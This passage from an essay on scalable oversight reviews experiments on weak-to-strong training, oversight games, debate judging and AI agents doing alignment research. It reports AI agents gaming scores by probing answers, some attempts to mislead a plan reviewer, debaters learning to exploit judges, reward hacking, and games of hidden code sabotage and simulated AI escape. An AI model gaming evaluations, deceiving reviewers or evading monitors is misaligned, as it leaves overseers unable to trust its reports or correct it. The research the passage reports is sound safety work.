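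A comprehensive rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, based on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, took effect in February 2026 ("Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy", Anthropic, April 2026). Semafor reported that the company also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors ("Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", February 2026).

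That condition fits badly with the rest of the bet. Regular tests are most useful when progress is gradual, because developers then have time to respond to the results. But Christiano expected gradual progress to keep rivals close together, and a developer no longer promises to stop when its rivals are close behind.

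## How well does oversight hold as the gap widens?

The threefold reach in the last section was a made-up number. To measure an overseer's actual reach, researchers need tasks with known answers and pairs of unequal systems, so they can check whether the weaker system's supervision worked. OpenAI published the best-known experiment of this kind in December 2023, more than two years after Christiano left.

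### Weak labels for strong models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers and then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels. The researchers also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the highest score it could reasonably reach. They then calculated

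share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. In almost every pairing, the student did better than its supervisor. This may be because a large model has already learned a great deal from text, so the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities people want it to use.

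The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The effect of the gap depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student, the share | Training through intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Helps a little |
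| Chess puzzles | Over 40% across some small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | Falls | Helps clearly |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little | Doesn't help |

The third task had the worst results, and it is the most relevant to oversight because it is what a reward model does. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy on this task rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the training examples once, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes.

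On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues changed the training method to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also traces the main limits to the weak model and to what the training rewards, and warns against training the student too long on weak labels.

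### Three small steps instead of one large one

The last column of the table shows the results of a direct test of small steps in training. A small model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labelled examples for a still larger one, which labelled examples for the final student. Burns and colleagues cite Christiano among the sources of the idea.

An invented example shows why training through a series of intermediate models might help on one task and not on another. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and three successively larger models would score 70%, 80% and 90% if they learned from correct answers. Each student then supervises the next. If each small step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the student could reach with correct answers, the three students score 64%, 70.4% and 78.2%. If a single large step recovers only 10%, the largest model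 scores 63%. Small steps are much better in this case, which resembles chess. But if small steps recover 20% and the large step recovers 50%, the three students score 62%, 65.6% and 70.5%, while the single step reaches 75%.

Small steps help when supervision gets worse as the gap widens, which is what Christiano expected. That pattern appeared in chess but not on the language benchmarks. On preference prediction, supervision was already poor across fairly small gaps, so dividing a large gap into smaller ones didn't help.

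This evidence concerns a developer's choice of training scheme, and would be the same whether AI was changing the world gradually or abruptly. It also only partly tests iterated amplification, because each intermediate model labelled the examples alone, without copies of itself to consult.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) came a little closer to that part of the scheme. It combined several weak models, training each new one to focus on the earlier ones' mistakes, and had the group label hard questions for a stronger student. The group improved by up to 6% and the student by up to 3.2%. Christiano thought even small gains would be enough if they compounded over many rounds, but this experiment had only one generation of student, and the weak models pooled their answers without splitting up the questions.

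The OpenAI experiment probably makes it look easier than it is for people to supervise much more capable systems, partly because its models had already read plenty of human writing about the kinds of question in the tests. The labels only had to bring out knowledge that was already familiar to the models. A system far more capable than people might have worked out things that no person ever wrote down, and those could be harder to bring out.

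The second concerns how readily students imitate their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students did so less than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but nobody had trained them to predict what small language models say. Future systems will have read vast amounts of human text and may be very good at predicting what a human overseer would say, including when she is wrong. Such a system could agree with her labels perfectly and still recover none of the performance gap. ARC's diamond example describes the same danger.

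### Four games between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relationship between the capability gap and the overseer's chance of success. They had language models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The scores use the *Elo* system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11.

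| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains from greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find a secret killer in the group | Both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that somebody has hidden a fault in a program | Both sides, saboteurs more | 10.0% |
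| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping during five simulated months | The monitor, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge does hardly better than a coin toss, which would be right half of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs.

The third column is better news for debate. The debaters' success did not rise with their general ability, so a judge did not do worse when the debaters were more capable. Irving and his co-authors had hoped for this in 2018. On one of the four sets of questions, however, a more capable judge hardly did better either. The debaters were also following instructions to argue against each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

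Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. More capable saboteurs won more often, mainly because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work. When a hidden fault did work, they were no better than less capable saboteurs at getting it past the overseer.

All four percentages are extrapolations. The most capable model in the study was only 274 points above the least capable, so no two players were 400 points apart. The figures assume that the trends continue in a straight line. A saboteur that suddenly learned to write faults no overseer could recognise would break the trend, and this is the most important possibility for systems far more capable than their overseers.

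### How many steps are best?

Engels and colleagues then calculated what happens when developers split one large gap into several smaller ones. Each model that passes its check oversees the next, and oversight succeeds only if every overseer in the chain wins.

In the simplest case, the game-playing skill of both sides rises at the same rate as their general ability. Let D be the total gap, n the number of steps, and A the overseer's *edge*, meaning how many points ahead it would be against an opponent with the same general ability. The chance that all n overseers win is then

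P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

For a total gap of 600 points, the formula gives these results:

| Overseer's edge | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 400 points | 24.0% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| 800 points | 76.0% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 90.0% |

Adding steps brings each overseer closer to the model it has to judge, which raises its chance of winning, but it also increases the number of contests that overseers must win. With an edge of 400 points, three steps nearly double the chance of success compared with one. Each added step makes failure more likely when there is no edge, because even the smallest step is at best an even contest.

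This is the closest thing to a quantitative test of Christiano's reasoning, and it supports him only if the overseer starts with an advantage, since small steps can't create one. In iterated amplification, the advantage is supposed to come from the team of copies that helps the overseer. In three of the four games, the overseer was a single model. In the fourth, Mafia, there were five villagers, but they didn't know which of the others to trust.

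The formula is a poor guide to steps as small as single training updates, the size Christiano had in mind. Even with an 800-point edge, an overseer loses about 1% of contests against an equally capable system, so the formula gives a chain of a million updates practically no chance of success. But consecutive updates aren't independent contests. If the overseer misses a problem after one update, it may still be able to find it after the next, and a single missed problem need not ruin the whole run.

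The formula may also be too generous, because it treats a model that passes its test as fully trustworthy when it becomes the next overseer. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They say that in a real chain, dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink.

### Debate with weaker judges in 2026

Experiments on debate since 2018 have had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the clearest gains came when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may have helped there mainly as a way of finding evidence. They asked whether it also helps a judge who can see everything but is less capable than the debaters.

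In their version, a model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. For comparison, the same judge also judges answers using only the first model's argument, with no critic.

The critic raised the judges' scores in three of five model pairings. The gain was 14.0 points when one size of Qwen3.5 judged another, 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The other two pairings showed no clear change. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which training would otherwise reward.

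The size of the gap between debater and judge does not explain these results well. In the successful Qwen pairing, the larger model could solve 73.7% of the programming problems alone and the judge could solve 65.2%. In one of the failures, also between Qwen models, the gap was wider, at 65.2% and 52.0%. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view as if it were testimony.

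So a debate judge needs the critic to be ahead of her in one particular respect. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That is convenient for developers, but we can learn little from the experiment about long debates, where Barnes and Christiano ran into arguments nobody could check.

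A judge also needs some minimum ability. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) compared judges of different strengths in a series of debate tournaments. All of them ranked the debaters in the same order except the weakest, Mistral 7B, which couldn't tell them apart. The paper concludes that weaker judges could meaningfully assess even superintelligent debaters. That goes well beyond the evidence, because judges can agree on who argues best without knowing who is right.

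The largest recent experiment with people gave a more modest result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects debated, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief.

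Reading debates raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, so the participants who read debates learned something from hearing both sides. Groups did better, and a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

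AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These judges had much less room to improve than the human participants. Even so, a developer replacing people with cheaper AI judges could not assume that debate would help those judges.

Both of these 2026 experiments test whether debate helps across a gap that already exists. Neither trained the debaters, so they don't bear on small steps in training or on gradual progress in the world. The gap was also of a limited kind, since Carro's participants could have looked up the facts they lacked, and Elasky's judges could check an answer by working through an example. Someone judging a new design for a chemical plant may not be able to do either.

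Training gives debaters a reason to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report two other results from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge made them more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted, compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

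### AI systems that help align other AI systems

Christiano expected existing AI systems to help with the next ones. In 2026, several studies from Anthropic tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces particular safety failures, such as flattering the user, by training a model further.

The next month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced a more ambitious project, in which agents worked on weak-to-strong training itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak model and a stronger one about eight times its size. The agents had to find a way to use the weaker model's labels to train the stronger one to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods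 and had recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

This is a striking result on the kind of task where OpenAI's methods had done worst. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some worked out the correct answers to individual questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

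*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test. Its announcement had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten problems, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to retrain a small model and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

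Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, because they had up to eight hours to propose one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

All of these agents were more capable than the models they worked on. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, which is the case Christiano cared about. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best data set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated test of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

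This is evidence that a weaker system can help align its successor, but only across a very small step. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, and the best models have recently improved by that much in about seven weeks. Going from o1 to GPT-6 Astra would take about twelve steps of that size, and Chen and colleagues tested one. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to align it from scratch.

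Gradual progress makes such experiments easier to arrange, because it leaves developers with a recent model only a little behind the next, but it doesn't guarantee that alignment research will keep up. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will show up only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even if the agents are good researchers.

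They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. They caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The more basic limit is that the researchers had chosen the ten problems and the tests beforehand. Sonnet 5 had to raise a score, not decide whether a more capable model was trustworthy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, covers research that has no such score. It assumes that the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it, and argues that they could still produce a convincing case for safety containing a serious mistake that neither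 they nor people notice. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system, and would use it to help align the one after.
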